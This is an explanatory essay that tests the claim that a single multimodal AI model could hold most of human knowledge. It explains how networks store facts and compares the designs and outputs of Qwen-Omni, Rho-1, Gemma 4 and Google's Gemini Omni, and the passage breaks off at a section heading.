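# Will One Multimodal AI Model Hold Most of Human Knowledge?

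## The claim and what would have to be true

A multimodal AI model is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that handles more than one kind of data. It may read text and photographs, or answer a spoken question aloud. Developers used to build such systems mostly by joining separately trained networks. Many now train one network on several kinds of data at once, and some people in the field expect this work to lead to a single network that holds most of human knowledge. It would store that knowledge in one set of numbers and return it on request as prose, a diagram, speech or film, whereas a library stores it in documents that people have to find and read.

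Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a strong version of this claim in *Import AI 384*, the 2 September issue of his newsletter on AI research. He wrote that everything "is going to be learned and embedded as a representation into an AI system". In his view, AI systems could then call up any of these representations and bring them to life, for instance by turning a frame of live video into a playable game.

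He was prompted by GameNGen, a Google system in which a neural network runs the 1993 shooting game DOOM. Google's researchers had an AI agent play the game and recorded its sessions. They trained an image-generating network on the recordings to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The system runs at 20 frames a second on one chip. Ten people compared clips of 1.6 or 3.2 seconds with footage of the real game and identified the real footage about 58% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

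So the network had learned how DOOM looks and responds, at least for a few seconds at a stretch. That is a long way from learning everything, and Clark offers few steps in between. Research has since moved in his direction. A later issue of Import AI covered networks that generate playable versions of Minecraft and Quake. Such simulators are now called world models, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 433*, described one from Stanford and Tsinghua universities that lets robots rehearse tasks before trying them. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) reported a year full of world-model announcements. But a world model, in Clark's own description, learns a specific environment, so even a hundred of them would not amount to one network that also knows contract law.

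Haiwen Diao and colleagues at the Chinese company SenseTime make a more technical version of the claim in *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a May report on a model that reads and produces both text and images. They conclude that unified models "begin to internalize a coherent abstraction of the world itself". Their evidence is a long series of test scores, and the results on knowledge are uneven. On WISE, which checks whether generated pictures respect cultural and scientific facts, their larger version scored 0.81 when it reasoned in writing first, close to the 0.87 of Google's Nano Banana Pro. On the hard knowledge items of BizGenEval, a test of business graphics, their two versions scored 3.5 and 2.0 out of 100, while the Google model scored 82.6. Any abstraction SenseNova-U1 has formed does not supply the facts needed for those items.

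Neither statement has a date or a unit of measurement. Clark says only "ultimately" about timing, and a model could "begin to" internalize the world in any year. Nobody can check a claim in that form, but we can define some terms and work out what its holders would have to accept.

### How a network comes to hold a fact

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, which were loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a parameter or weight. The larger SenseNova-U1 model has about 38 billion weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers in a network that reads images may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects. The network learns these responses in training, when an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes, rather than being programmed with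 them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's modalities as the kinds of data it can usefully take in and produce. The common ones are text, images, sound and video, and robot actions also count. A universal multimodal model would take in and produce every common modality with one network. A natively multimodal model is trained on several modalities together.

The network reads and writes every modality in small units called tokens. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) gives words in text and patches in images as examples, and a long word may split into several tokens. In SenseNova-U1, an image token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Some networks, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. The larger SenseNova-U1, for example, uses roughly 3 billion of its 38 billion parameters at a time.

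Training consists of prediction. Give the network the words "The capital of France is" and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up what really comes next, "Paris", and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the true next token)

A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next stretch of text. For pictures, SenseNova-U1's developers add random noise to an image and train the network to predict the clean one. In both cases, weights that encode something true about Paris, or about the stripes on a zebra, predict better than weights that do not. No step of the procedure assigns a fact to a particular place in the weights.

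In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this under controlled conditions. They invented people, gave each a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city, and trained small language models on biographies assembled from stock sentences. They then tested the models on wordings that had never appeared with that person, so that memorizing sentences would not help. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people, before the models started to connect individual people to their facts. Hallucinations, here confident wrong answers about people absent from the training data, appeared at the same time as this knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues call the whole process lossy compression because the weights keep only some of the information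 in the text.

A model can combine facts that survive the compression to answer a question. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity in the network that represented Dallas being in Texas, which then fed into activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but the swap is good evidence that the model combined two stored facts rather than repeating a memorized answer to the whole question.

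Storage of this kind favors facts that the training text repeats. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this pattern appears early in training. Because facts share weights, new training can also damage old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught invented facts to eight open models, then trained the models further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, though they could still often recognize them.

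Everyday products make all this hard to see because they use more than a model's weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other software. What a model can answer from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. Retrieval means looking information up in a search engine, database or document while answering. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats weights as part of the model because training sets them and they usually stay fixed after release, and treats a database that the model searches as part of the system around it. The forecast is about the model, so a chatbot that finds the population of Tuvalu on the web has not shown that its model holds the figure.

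### Three meanings of "most of human knowledge"

The weakest reading of the claim is that the model can answer most of the questions people ask. A stricter reading is that it holds most recorded facts, such as league results, parish registers and species descriptions, whether or not anyone ever asks about them. The broadest reading also includes knowledge nobody has written down, especially tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready.

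It is easy to slide from answering most questions to holding most recorded facts, and a small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose there are a million facts, and people ask about each in proportion to 1 divided by its rank. The second most popular fact then draws half as many questions as the top one, and the thousandth draws a thousandth as many. Now take a model that knows only the 100,000 most popular facts and nothing else. Its share of questions answered is

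(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 12.09 ÷ 14.39 ≈ 84%.

The model answers 84% of the questions while knowing only 10% of the facts. Even the thousand most requested facts, 0.1% of the total, would cover 52% of questions, and each tenfold increase in facts adds another 16 percentage points. To answer 99% of questions, the model would have to know about 87% of the facts. The 900,000 facts the model doesn't know are rarely requested, and researchers call them the long tail.

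The 1/rank rule is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If demand fell more slowly, in proportion to 1 over the square root of the rank, the top 10% of facts would cover only about 32% of questions. If it fell as 1 over the rank to the power 1.5, they would cover more than 99%. Zucchet and colleagues also used inverse power laws, to make some of their invented people appear far more often than others. The calculation also assumes that the facts people ask about are the ones that models learn first. That is roughly plausible, since popular subjects get more coverage, but people often need obscure facts, as when a tenant asks about one clause in a local by-law.

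Real models show the split. Davidson and colleagues tested two flagship model families of early 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, on three kinds of public records from 2002 to 2024. Both families were right more than 90% of the time on closing prices of the S&P 500, the American stock index. GPT 5.4 was right about half the time on basketball scores from around 2013. The models did not reliably know the winning lottery numbers for any year, and hardly anyone writes about those after the draw. A model could miss most public records like these and still seem to know everything to people who ask it ordinary questions.

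The arithmetic leaves out know-how, because nobody can list it and rank it. Clark's "everything" presumably includes it, and his example of GameNGen is better evidence about know-how than about facts, because the model learned how DOOM behaves from recorded play, without a manual. But a recording of the screen captures nearly all that matters to a player of DOOM, while a recording of the baker leaves out the feel of the dough.

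### Six conditions

Six things would have to be true for one model to hold most of human knowledge in its weights. How demanding each one is depends on which of the three readings of the claim is meant.

1. One network handles all the modalities. This comes in degrees. SenseNova-U1 runs text and images through a shared attention step, in which tokens exchange information, but keeps one set of weights for understanding and another for generating. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) sets out the wider choice. The same network designs work on many modalities, which favors merging them, yet merged models are harder to interpret and control, which favors separate modules. A product can also look like one model and consist of several, so the question has to be put to each one, Google's Gemini Omni included.

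2. The network has room for the facts. A finite set of weights can store only a finite amount, and how many facts fit per billion weights is something researchers can measure. In the worked example, holding every fact takes ten times the room that answering 84% of the questions does.

3. The model can recall what it has stored. Recognition and recall come apart here as they do in people. On those basketball games GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time when asked to confirm it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. What a model does when recall fails also matters. One measure, the hallucination rate, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and counts the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. A model that misses 40 questions, with 30 wrong answers and 10 refusals, has a rate of 75%.

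4. What the model learns in one modality serves the others. If it has read that whales beat their tails up and down, it should draw and animate them that way. Otherwise it has to learn the same fact again for each modality, and one network has little advantage over several. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* offers some encouragement, noting that models trained on text alone already encode something about how things look. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds a reason to expect more from joint training: sights, sounds and words usually have a common cause in the world, so a network that meets them together can learn how they hang together.

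5. The knowledge reaches the training data. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* states the limit as well, since a model can internalize only the regularities that are present in what it encounters. No amount of extra computing power recovers a book that nobody scanned or a technique that nobody filmed. This condition bites hardest on the reading that includes know-how.

6. Builders prefer storing facts to looking them up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained language models alongside a database and left the retrieved facts out of the loss, so that the models gained nothing by memorizing them and learned to look them up instead. On standard tests the models were competitive with much larger ones, and editing the database is easier than editing weights. If that approach turns out cheaper at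 scale, the forecast could fail with the other five conditions satisfied, because nobody would pay to put the long tail into the weights.

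## How one network handles several kinds of data, in Qwen-Omni and Rho-1

Whether one network can handle every modality is easiest to judge from systems whose makers have published how they work, such as two recent ones from Alibaba and Reka. Alibaba's Qwen-Omni takes in text, images, sound and video and answers in text or speech, but it can't draw. Reka, a much smaller company, announced its model in *Rho-1* (October 2026). That model can draw and animate, but Reka doesn't list sound among the things it understands or generates.

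The newest Qwen-Omni model is Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in September in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). Many of its parts come from the April version, which the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) explains more fully. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is built around a language model called the Thinker, which reads every kind of input and writes text. A companion network, the Talker, turns that text into speech.

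### Following a spoken question through Qwen-Omni

Suppose someone shows the model a 20-second clip from a kitchen and asks aloud, "What did she drop just before the phone rang?" The model has to interpret the question, find when the phone rings in the audio, and check the frames before that moment.

Qwen's software turns the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder, a neural network that only processes sound, merges every 16 columns into one token, so each token covers 160 milliseconds and a second of sound becomes 6.25 tokens. A four-second question would take 25 tokens, and the clip's soundtrack takes 125.

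A sound token is a vector, a list of numbers that the encoder computes for each slice of sound. For written text, the software uses no encoder. It splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 250,000 and looks up a stored vector for each piece. A vision encoder turns patches of each frame into vectors of the same length as the others. The vectors can then form a single sequence, and the Thinker processes them all in the same way.

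Pictures use most of the tokens in a video. Qwen3.5-Omni's limit of 256,000 tokens can hold ten hours of audio, but only a little over 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second. The video takes roughly 640 tokens per second, about a hundred times the rate for sound. At that rate, the kitchen clip would take nearly 13,000 tokens, almost all of them for the picture. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash raises the limit to a million tokens.

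To find what happened "just before" the ringing, the model needs to know when each sound and frame occurred. The software puts the tokens in order of time and inserts timestamps between them as ordinary text, in seconds. Earlier versions relied on position numbers attached to each token, but the Qwen team found that in long videos these grew so large and sparse that the model lost track of events far apart. With a written timestamp beside the ringing and another beside each frame, the model can find the right frames partly by reading.

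Inside the Thinker, attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network gives every earlier token a score s for its relevance to the current one and converts the scores into shares:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

If three earlier tokens score 2, 0 and 0, their shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%, so the current token takes in mostly information from the first. The formula is the same whether a token came from sound, images or text. The word "phone" in the question can therefore draw on the sound of ringing, and later layers can draw on the frames with earlier timestamps. Training has to produce the scores that make this work, and a real network does it over many layers in ways that researchers can trace only in part.

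Comparing every token with every earlier one takes about 80 million comparisons per layer for the kitchen clip, and 500 billion for a million tokens. To reduce this work, some layers of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash keep a running summary of fixed size instead of making these comparisons. In the other layers, a small indexer picks out the blocks of earlier tokens that look relevant, and the network compares each token only with those.

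The model does better still on long recordings when it fetches only parts of them. On OmniVideoBench, a test of questions about videos with sound, it answered 63.4% correctly when it received the whole video at once. When it could use tools to fetch segments it selected, it answered 67.8% correctly and used about 46% fewer tokens. This is a small example of looking things up working better than holding them all, although here the model held a video in its working memory, not facts in its weights.

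The Thinker then writes its answer one token at a time, adding each to the line before it predicts the next.

### Turning the answer into speech

The Talker starts before the answer is complete. It receives the Thinker's text as the Thinker generates it, along with the Thinker's internal representations of the conversation, and uses them to set tone, loudness and pace. It outputs a stream of codes for sound.

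Each moment of speech needs several codes, a coarse one followed by finer corrections. The number 7.3, for example, could be stored as 5 from a coarse list of 0, 5 and 10, plus 2 from a finer list and 0.3 from an even finer one. The Talker predicts the coarse code, a small add-on module predicts the corrections, and a decoder turns the codes into a sound wave.

Text and speech run at different speeds because a short written word may take a while to say. Earlier Qwen versions sometimes skipped words or misread numbers when the two streams fell out of sync. To keep the speech from getting ahead of the text, the team interleaves both in a single stream and never lets the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens exceed the ratio for the whole sentence. If a sentence has 10 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, the ratio is 6, so by the third text token the Talker can have produced at most 18 speech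 tokens.

In Alibaba's timing tests on 20-second video clips with sound, the first text arrived after 0.98 seconds and the first speech after 1.35 seconds. The answers were more than 200 tokens long, which take over two seconds to write, so the speech began well before the text was complete.

This arrangement matters for the forecast because the Talker doesn't need to store what fell on the kitchen floor. The Thinker supplies the fact, and putting it into speech takes little extra work. Understanding speech is harder. While training Qwen3.5-Omni, the team found that the model answered spoken questions noticeably worse than the same questions in writing, even though one network handled both. They had the model answer the written version, then trained it to give that answer to the spoken one. In the newer report, they still describe spoken questions as the harder case after the first stage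 of fine-tuning, and they use further training to even out the difference.

### Producing pictures with the same network

The Thinker and Talker design suits speech because a spoken answer is mostly text with a voice added. A picture of a lighthouse contains far more information than any sentence about it, and developers have two main ways to make a network that writes text also generate images.

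One approach is to treat images like text. A separate tool learns a fixed list of small visual patterns, perhaps 8,192, and replaces each patch of an image with the number of the closest pattern. The network then learns to predict these numbers one by one, with the same loss it uses for pieces of words. A decoder turns the numbers back into an image. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, works this way, as does Emu3.5, a larger 2025 model that also produces video.

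Replacing each patch with one of 8,192 numbered patterns loses detail. Each number carries 13 bits of information, so an image of 1,024 patches comes to about 13,000 bits, while a raw color image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 6.3 million. Much of the raw data is redundant, but fine texture and small lettering can easily be lost. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at Tencent, gives this loss as the reason most leading models that read images use encoders with continuous output, as Qwen does. Generating an image is also slow, because the model must predict the 1,024 patches one after another.

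The other way is diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up over several passes. As with SenseNova-U1, training mixes real pictures with noise, commonly like this:

noisy picture = (1 − t) × clean picture + t × noise

Here t runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. If a pixel's true value is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, then at t = 0.5 the network receives 0.2, halfway between them, along with the caption and the rest of the conversation, and estimates the clean value. If it estimates 0.7, the error is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Training repeats this for every pixel, at every level of noise, over very many pictures.

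To make a new picture, the program starts at t = 1 with pure noise and moves toward the network's estimate in steps. If there are eight steps and the network's first estimate for a pixel at −0.4 is 0.6, the pixel moves an eighth of the way, to −0.275. The network then makes a new estimate, which is usually better because the other pixels have become clearer too. The eighth step takes the pixel all the way to the latest estimate. Each pass updates all the patches together, so eight passes can replace a thousand predictions. But diffusion needs its own loss and usually its own weights, which makes it harder to fit into a network built to predict words.

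### Rho-1, one session in one network

Rho-1 combines the two kinds of prediction. It has 19 billion parameters, and Reka trained it from scratch, whereas Alibaba started from a finished language model. Training took about three months on 320 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That is a modest amount of computing by the standards of the largest companies.

Its design has two parallel stacks of layers, one for understanding and one for generation, joined at each level by shared attention. Text and finished images go into the understanding stack, which predicts the next word. The picture or clip being made goes into the generation stack as noise, in a compressed form, and that stack predicts how to turn it into a clean version. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. The released demonstration uses a distilled version, a copy trained to need fewer steps, which makes a picture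 in eight passes.

The layout closely resembles that of SenseNova-U1. So what companies like to call "one neural network" is two sets of weights that exchange information through attention. The generation stack can use what the understanding stack has computed about a scene, but it still needs its own weights to encode what a lighthouse looks like.

Reka demonstrates Rho-1 in a session of five requests. The model draws a red-and-white lighthouse on a headland, puts a box around it, animates the picture as a drone approaching, and turns the video into a snowstorm while keeping the building and the camera movement. Finally, the user asks what changed between the two videos. Reka stresses that no other model took part, since every picture, box and sentence stayed in the same memory.

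Rho-1 makes a small mistake in the last turn, where its displayed reasoning describes the first video as "clear, sunny, with falling snow". Its answer leaves out the snow and gets the comparison right. The mistake shows that a model can misdescribe a video it made two turns earlier, but one session that the company chose is weak evidence of reliability.

Reka argues that the usual alternative, a planning model that hands jobs to specialists, loses time at every handoff and gives each specialist only a narrow request. The argument is strongest for editing. A separate video generator told to "make it a heavy snowstorm" would also need the original clip, which Rho-1 already has in memory. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash shows that handoffs can still work. To make a music video, it listens to the song, writes a script, plans the shots, calls on tools to produce them and then checks the results. This approach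 lets Alibaba replace the picture generator without retraining the Thinker, but it also keeps the generator's knowledge of how things look outside the model.

Rho-1 would also handle the kitchen question differently. Reka doesn't list sound among the model's abilities, so somebody would have to type the question, and Rho-1 wouldn't detect the phone ringing.

### Reading without encoders

Qwen's encoders were already trained before they were joined to the Thinker, which was itself a finished language model. The audio encoder in Qwen3.5-Omni was trained on 40 million hours of recordings, with transcripts written by another Alibaba model. In the first stage of joint training, the team froze the Thinker's weights and adjusted only the encoders and the adapters that connect them to it, until the Thinker could use their output. Then they unfroze its weights and trained the whole system together.

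This history affects whether the model counts as natively multimodal. An and colleagues judge that by how deeply a model's parts merge. They call a frozen language model with encoders attached late fusion, and don't count it as native. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed a backbone that trains on all the modalities. In early fusion, a single network with no independent encoders receives everything in a shared form from the start. Qwen-Omni fits their description of mid-fusion.

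Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five open models, and the 12-billion-parameter one has no encoders. It cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, each represented by 6,912 numbers, with three color values per pixel. A single matrix multiplication turns these numbers into a vector that the language model can process, and a position label marks where the square belongs in the image. This step has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million in the vision encoder of the larger Gemma models.

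Sound gets even less preparation. The software cuts the recording into 40-millisecond pieces, each with 640 measurements of air pressure, and projects them directly into the model. That gives 25 tokens a second, so the four-second question from the kitchen would take 100 tokens, compared with 25 in Qwen. The main network does the work that Qwen's encoder does beforehand.

Google's scores suggest that this works but gives no clear advantage. In translating speech from six languages into English, Gemma 4 12B averaged 41.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the much smaller E4B, which has an audio encoder, averaged 41.0. On MMMU Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, the 12B model scored 69.1. That is about what you would expect for its size, since E4B scored 52.6 and a 26-billion-parameter model with an encoder scored 73.8. Google didn't publish a 12B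 model with encoders for comparison, so the effect of removing them is unknown.

The encoder-free design is attractive for the forecast because the main network learns directly from raw sound and pictures, without a separately trained network filtering them first. An encoder that learned mainly from transcripts may discard information that transcripts leave out, such as the sound of a failing bearing.

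### What the training mix contains

Alibaba has published how much of each kind of data went into the main stage of joint training for both of its 2026 models.

| Kind of data | Qwen3.5-Omni, trillion tokens | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 (21%) | 1.1 (42%) |
| Sound | 1.99 (46%) | 0.7 (27%) |
| Images | 0.95 (22%) | 0.35 (13%) |
| Video without sound | 0.14 (3%) | 0.15 (6%) |
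| Video with sound | 0.29 (7%) | 0.3 (12%) |

Text probably still makes up most of what both 2026 models were trained on, although it is a minority in their figures. Those figures leave out the training of the language models they were built from, which had already been trained on a great deal of text before any audio. The 18 trillion text tokens reported for Qwen2.5-Omni in 2025, against about 1.2 trillion for images, video and audio together, include that earlier stage.

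Token counts are also a poor measure of content. At 6.25 tokens a second, an hour of speech takes 22,500 tokens, while a transcript of the same hour, about 9,000 words, would take perhaps 12,000. So a sound token carries roughly half as many words as a text token, but it also encodes voices, accents and background noise. If all 0.7 trillion sound tokens in the Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash mix came from recordings, they would amount to about 31 million hours. Somebody will also have written down much of what people say in those hours.

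Between the April and September versions, the team cut the share of sound by almost two thirds and raised the share of text. The word error rate on FLEURS, a speech recognition test in 60 languages, rose from 7.2% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to 9.3% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The smaller share of sound might be the cause, but this comparison isn't enough to tell, because the two models also differ in size class and design, and the newer one was far better at telling several speakers apart.

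### Does adding sound cost the model anything?

If training a network on audio displaces some of what it learned from text, a universal model would know less than a specialist of the same size, and the forecast would require bigger models than it appears to. The Qwen team says Qwen3.5-Omni kept its text and vision performance "without degradation" compared with Qwen models of the same size that don't handle audio.

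The team's evidence comes from testing Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus against Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, its counterpart without sound. On the 14 text tests, the Omni model scored lower on 12, the same on one and higher on one. The average difference was 1.4 points. Most gaps were small, and the largest was five points, on a test of reading long documents. On the four general knowledge tests, the Omni model scored 0.1 to 1.0 points lower. A half-point gap on one test could easily be noise, but random differences would rarely favor the same model on 12 of the 13 tests that weren't tied. "A small loss" describes these results better than "without degradation".

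Results on pictures were more mixed. On still images, the Omni model was lower on 15 of 24 scores and higher on 8, mostly by a point or two. It scored higher on all six video tests, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The team credits joint training on video and sound, which is plausible because a soundtrack often helps a viewer understand what the picture shows. *OmniVinci* (2026), a paper on another open model that combines vision and sound, also reports that the modalities reinforce each other in perception and reasoning. Neither finding is about how many facts a model stores.

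By September the small loss on text had disappeared. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash beat its counterpart Qwen3.8-Flash on six of nine text tests and trailed on three, with every gap under one and a half points. It scored 91.0 to Qwen3.8-Flash's 91.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 36.5 to 35.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Results with images were again mixed.

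The team first trained separate specialist models for coding, vision, sound and other areas, then trained a single model on the specialists' answers. They give reducing interference between modalities as one reason, so mixing all the data without such care apparently makes the model somewhat worse.

Both counterparts already read images, so the comparison tests whether a model that reads and sees can also learn to hear, not how much a language model loses by learning to see. The Omni models also had extra training that their counterparts lacked, trillions of tokens with plenty of text among them, which could hide a loss of ability. The comparison doesn't test image generation either, because the Thinker doesn't generate pictures. Speaking adds little to the Thinker's work because the Talker has its own weights, whereas generating images and video with the same weights used for text would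 place greater demands on a network. Rho-1 and SenseNova-U1 avoid much of that demand by giving generation separate weights, so they don't test it either.

Gemma 4 offers a hint about how companies weigh this trade-off in practice. The Gemma team gave sound to the three smaller models, which suit phones and laptops, and left it out of the two largest. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* shows that size has a large effect on knowledge-heavy tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, the 31B model scored 85.2, the 12B model 77.2 and the 2.3B model 60.0. Qwen3.5-Omni lost only about a point from adding sound, so a builder who wants a model to know more gains far more from making it bigger than from removing a modality.

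### What each system cannot produce

All three systems fall short of a universal multimodal model, each in its own place.

| System | Takes in | Produces | Does not produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Text, images, sound, video | Text, speech | Images, video, music, robot actions |
| Rho-1 | Text, images, video | Text, images, video, robot actions | Sound |
| Gemma 4 12B | Text, images, sound | Text | Anything else |

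In May 2026, An and colleagues surveyed more than forty models with open weights or a published technical report, and none of them produces text, images, sound and video together. LongCat-Next reads and generates text, images and sound but no video. Emu3.5 generates text, images and video but no sound. LTX-2.3 makes video with a soundtrack but can't generate text. Rho-1, released five months later, adds robot actions to Emu3.5's outputs but still lacks sound. The survey leaves out closed systems such as Google's Gemini Omni.

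## How close Gemini Omni and Gemini 4 come to a single system

Google sells models for every common modality. In May 2026, at its annual developer conference, it announced Gemini Omni as the start of an effort to build models that turn any kind of input into any kind of output. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Omni*, uses the slogan "Create anything from anything, starting with video". Kurian (2026), the head of Google Cloud, told business customers that Omni would let them "generate any output from any input", also starting with video.

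Six months later, Omni's only outputs were text and videos with soundtracks. Google's strongest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, came out in the autumn as a separate line.

### What Google has disclosed about Omni

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) is a model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model, its training data and its known weaknesses. It covers the first Omni model, and "Flash" is Google's label for its faster and cheaper versions. The model takes in text, images, sound and video and produces high-resolution video with sound. Google trained it on all four kinds of data, after filtering the videos for quality, safety and legal compliance and removing those whose content duplicated others.

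The sound and video in the training data also had captions "at different levels of detail". For a clip of a humpback whale, a brief caption might be "a whale swimming", while a long one might describe the tail going up and down, the murky water and the slow drift of the camera. The network trains on each clip with its caption, so it learns which words go with which movements and can later follow either short or long requests. If a caption leaves something out, the network has to learn it from the pixels alone. Google also lists "diverse synthetic captioning" among its safety measures, so software wrote at least some of the captions, and any mistakes it made went into the training data.

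Google admits to trouble with complex motion, keeping a scene consistent through repeated edits, and rendering text accurately. Text errors matter most for the forecast because the labels on a diagram or map contain much of its factual content.

The card does not make clear whether Omni is one network. Google writes that Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could describe either a pair of linked stacks like Rho-1's or a Gemini model that writes detailed instructions for a separate video generator. Under "Architecture", Google calls Omni a transformer, the standard attention-based design, with native support for several kinds of input, but does not explain how the model makes its output. At the launch, The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) noted that Google had not disclosed how Omni's architecture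 relates to that of Veo 3, its earlier video generator.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, a page for business customers, describes the next version as offering video and text "in a single model". A company can use that phrase for anything it sells under one name. Reka published Rho-1's architecture, but outsiders have only Google's phrase to go on for Omni.

### Which promised outputs have arrived

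Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote at the launch that image and audio output were "coming in time", The Next Web reported. Google also listed image generation in the model card among the abilities it planned to evaluate publicly once developers had access.

Two video updates followed. In August, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced more creative controls for developers. On 5 November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30% price cut. The previous limit was 10 seconds, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) in Android Authority. Users can now edit a clip over several turns without starting over, and Google promises more natural dialogue with matching lip movements.

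Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash did not yet output still images or standalone sound. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory's summary of Google's documentation, lists the outputs as text and video with sound. Text is the only addition since the May card, and Google Cloud had already listed it for version 1.1.

Paying developers cannot send the model audio, although the May card lists audio files as an input. Google Cloud marks audio as "Not supported" for version 1.1, and Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a reference page for programmers, lists only text, images and video. The model itself may well be able to work from a hummed tune.

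OpenAI similarly announced GPT-4o in May 2024 as one network trained on text, images and sound that could answer in all three, but its image output didn't reach ChatGPT users until March 2025.

Omni is closer to producing images than its list of outputs suggests, since a video is a series of pictures. TrustList reports that Google counts 5,792 output tokens per second of 720p video, or about 241 tokens per frame at 24 frames a second. A user could request a three-second clip of a motionless poster, keep one frame and pay about 21 cents. The lettering might be wrong, though, and Google already sells image models, called Nano Banana, that it promotes for their typography. So Omni's still images are probably not good enough to sell beside Nano Banana's.

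### Gemini 4 reads everything and writes text

Google opened Argon to developers, companies and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon as "our strongest model" and stressed its abilities in cybersecurity and on long tasks. Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, then released it generally on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

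Two independent model directories list different inputs for Argon. LLMBase's *All Models* lists text, images, sound, video and files, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists only text and images. The longer list is probably right. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe Argon's video understanding, and an earlier and cheaper general model, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), already took text, images, sound and video. Both directories list text as Argon's only output.

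The table leaves out Carbon because its inputs and outputs are harder to establish. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which already included the 5 November card for Omni 1.2 Flash, had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon. LLMBase lists Carbon's inputs and outputs as not available. The table's last column shows where each entry comes from.

| Model | Takes in | Produces | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
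| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Text, images, sound, video | Video with sound | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (August) | Text, images, video | Text, video with sound | Google Cloud |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (November) | Text, images, video | Text, video with sound | TrustList, from Google's documents |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | Text, images, sound, video | Text | Google DeepMind |
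| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Text, images, sound, video | Text | LLMBase |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July) | Text, images, sound, video | Text | Google DeepMind |

Google's general models can take in nearly every kind of input but answer only in text. For facts, this limit matters less to the forecast than it seems, because a model that can write down the date of a treaty holds that date whether or not it can draw the signing. The limit matters more for other kinds of knowledge. Argon could take in a recording of a nightingale and describe the song, but it cannot reproduce the sound, so a user cannot find out how much of it the model has learned.

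Gemini Robotics ER 2, in the last row, is a model for robots, but it produces only text. It reasons about a scene and plans the steps of a task, and another program has to move the robot's arm.

### One app, several networks

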